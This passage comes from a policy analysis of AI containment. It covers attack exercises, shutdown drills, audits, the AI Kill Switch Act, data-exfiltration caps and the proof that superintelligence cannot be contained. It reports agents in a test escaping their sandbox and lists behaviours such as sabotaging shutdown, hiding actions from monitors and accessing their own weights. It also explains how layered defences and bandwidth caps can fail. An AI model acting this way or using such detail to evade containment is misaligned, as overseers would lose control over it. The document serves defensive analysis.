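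However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and deal mainly with the last row of the failure-path table. A safety case based on them would do little to address a thief at a partner's site or a dishonest customer. OpenAI's own case for the September run had a sound structure, but OpenAI wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A reviewer has to test such assumptions as well as read the argument.

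### Attack exercises and shutdown drills

Most security tests check a single barrier. In an exercise across layers, the attackers are given a goal and choose their own route. Heron's developer could put a file of random numbers, the same size as the real weights, in its weight store and give a copy to its partner. The attackers would start with one contractor's password and try to steal either copy by any permitted method, including deceiving staff. Only a few managers would know about the exercise, so it would also test whether anyone else noticed the attack.

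The developer can then repeat the exercise with the attackers already past one layer. For example, if they start outside the sandbox but inside the network, the remaining protections should still stop them. If they can now reach everything, the other layers depended on the sandbox. Repeating this for each layer is expensive, but it tests whether the layers are independent more directly than reviewing documents does.

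Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked specifications for top-level attack exercises second among the field's most cost-effective priorities, incident-response plans third, and threat models for an AI that attacks the infrastructure it runs on fifth. Irregular, which helped write the paper, sells such attack exercises, but RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

A shutdown drill should measure the whole time from a violation to the model's last action, including how long it takes to raise an alert, reach a decision and stop the run. In September the alert came quickly, so faster detection would have saved little of the two and a half hours it took to stop the run.

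OpenAI's new Control Room addresses the slowest part. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research job having its own working stop mechanism. But a fault in Control Room could leave every job without a fast stop, so drills should include a second method, such as cutting power to a group of servers.

A cap on outgoing data also protects more when a run can be stopped quickly. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, an agent could send out about 11 gigabytes in two and a half hours, roughly 1% of Heron's one-terabyte weight file. OpenAI says Control Room can stop a job in 35 seconds, in which time the agent could send 44 megabytes. Together, the two protections work well against theft of the weights, but they do much less against an agent that needs to send only a stolen password or a short attack program.

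### What outsiders have verified

Outsiders have checked some parts of OpenAI's containment, but much of the evidence still comes from the company.

| Subject | What outsiders have been able to check |
|---|---|
| The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts |
| Repairs to the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found | Neither organisation has verified them |
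| Software flaws that OpenAI's own attack exercise found | Public records confirm some of the fixes |
| The new test environment as a whole | No independent auditor has examined all of it |
| Whether the new monitoring would have caught the July agents | The published result comes from OpenAI's own replay |
| OpenAI's measure of its models' progress | Outsiders can't verify the values, which come from the company's internal code |

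BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. A fairer test would be a new escape staged by an outside team.

The last row, from InfoCom, concerns perplexity, the measure OpenAI's leaders want to use to set common capability limits. A regulator that relied on the published values would have to trust the company's measurements to decide when stricter rules should begin.

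An audit can begin inside the company, as long as the auditors don't report to the team whose work they check. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. A company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best practice its peers already use on each criterion.

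The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres for outside audits, modelled on FedRAMP, the American government's process for authorising cloud services. Outside assessors would also help with safety cases, which developers now write and largely judge themselves.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A law could require some of these checks. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the proposal that most directly addresses the shutdown problem. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

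The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut the model down. It covers a model only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power, at cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes a model that sabotages an order to shut it down, hides its actions from monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. It also includes unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could then order a proportionate response, from slowing the model down to shutting it down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out the order because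 officials could not do so directly. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could still claim the exclusion. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends when a model reaches a system outside the test.

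A shutdown order also has no effect on stolen weights. It would help with misuse through a developer's own service, since the company must be able to suspend accounts that pose a risk of breaking the law. The bill does not itself require regular shutdown drills, and federal officials would check a shutdown after an emergency order, when a broken mechanism would already have failed. The department could close this gap by requiring timed drills in its rules.

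Lieu argues that the government had to improvise in June, when it used an export-control directive against Anthropic's models and had no options "between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". The episode supports him on this point, because a power to slow one function or suspend some accounts would have harmed ordinary customers much less.

Opponents doubt that officials could act quickly or wisely enough. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the requirements could become a "false baseline of safety" that companies meet and never exceed. He also thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop an intrusion. He is probably right about speed, because an agent can do a lot of damage before a cabinet secretary has consulted two other departments. The bill's main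 benefit would be to make companies build a working shutdown mechanism they can use themselves.

The power to issue these orders could also be misused. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a mistaken one could keep a model offline for a week before the department had to reconsider it. If the department didn't answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

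As of 26 November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't pass, he could reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their leadership and their party will control both chambers.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should replace stricter state laws, which could delay both bills.

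### How long protection has to last

Layers don't have to protect a model forever, because keeping it secret brings much less benefit once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both estimates come from tests, and an open model that matches Heron's scores may still be less useful to an attacker in practice.

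The lag gives a target for the cap on outgoing data. If Heron's weights lose most of their value to a thief after four months, an undetected theft should take at least that long. For a one-terabyte file, that means a limit of about 0.77 megabits per second, or 0.44 if the theft should take seven months. If the thief can compress each weight to four bits, the developer has to halve both limits. These caps are tight, but the first two are several times looser than the 0.13 megabits per second needed to protect the uncompressed file for two years.

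Defenders can do useful work in four months. Suppose a software company with early access to Heron needs 20 days to find and fix flaws in its products, and a hospital that uses them installs updates every three months. The hospital could have the fixes after 110 days, ten days before a comparable open model appears. If the company waits a month to start, or the hospital skips an update, attackers may be able to exploit the flaws before the hospital installs the fixes.

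Other defences take much longer. A power company can't replace all its old control equipment in four months, and making chips more tamper-resistant may take years. Biological vulnerabilities can't be fixed with an update, as software flaws can. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, a four-month lag may be too short for defenders to prepare, which strengthens the case for filtering dangerous knowledge from its training data.

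The four-month lag depends on containment, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a guaranteed minimum. It will shrink if rivals distil Heron's answers into an open-weight model, and it will fall to zero if a thief publishes the stolen weights.

### Can anyone contain a far more capable system?

Some critics think this planning is futile once a system becomes much more capable than people. The most formal version of their argument is the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned earlier, from *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). The proof concerns a hypothetical checker that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly decides whether running the program would harm people.

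1. Take any program T and any input I. Assume that running T harms nobody.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes.
4. Give it to the perfect checker. The checker's answer reveals whether T finishes.
5. This would work for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. The perfect checker therefore can't exist.

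The proof shows that any checker must give a wrong answer or never finish on some programs, but other programs can still be checked. For example, anyone can verify that a program which prints one word and stops is harmless. The result applies to a superintelligence because such a system might run any program, so nobody could limit the checker to easy cases.

Besides cutting the network connection, a developer can avoid the impossible task in other ways. It can use a checker that blocks every program it can't prove safe, although this also rejects some harmless programs. It can also stop every run after an hour, so it never needs to know whether the program would have finished.

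The proof also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. An isolated machine with fixed memory has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. A checker could in principle wait to see which happens, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, too many for this to be practical. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a particular restricted machine will escape, though refuting it wouldn't show that the machine is safe.

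The informal argument is more worrying because a useful system has to give people answers, and they may act on ones they can't fully check. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Blocking network access would not prevent this, because the system would influence people through the permitted channel. A developer could restrict the system to answers that people or simple programs can verify, such as mathematical proofs, but the system would then lose much of its value.

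The chance that all the layers fail together also rises with the model's ability. The figure of 0.01% assumed that each of four layers fails 10% of the time against a given attacker. If a more capable model can defeat each layer half the time, all four fail together in 6.25% of attempts, even without a common cause. If it defeats each one 90% of the time, all four fail in about 66% of attempts. Evidence that the layers held against one model doesn't automatically apply to a more capable successor, so a safety case should expire when one arrives.
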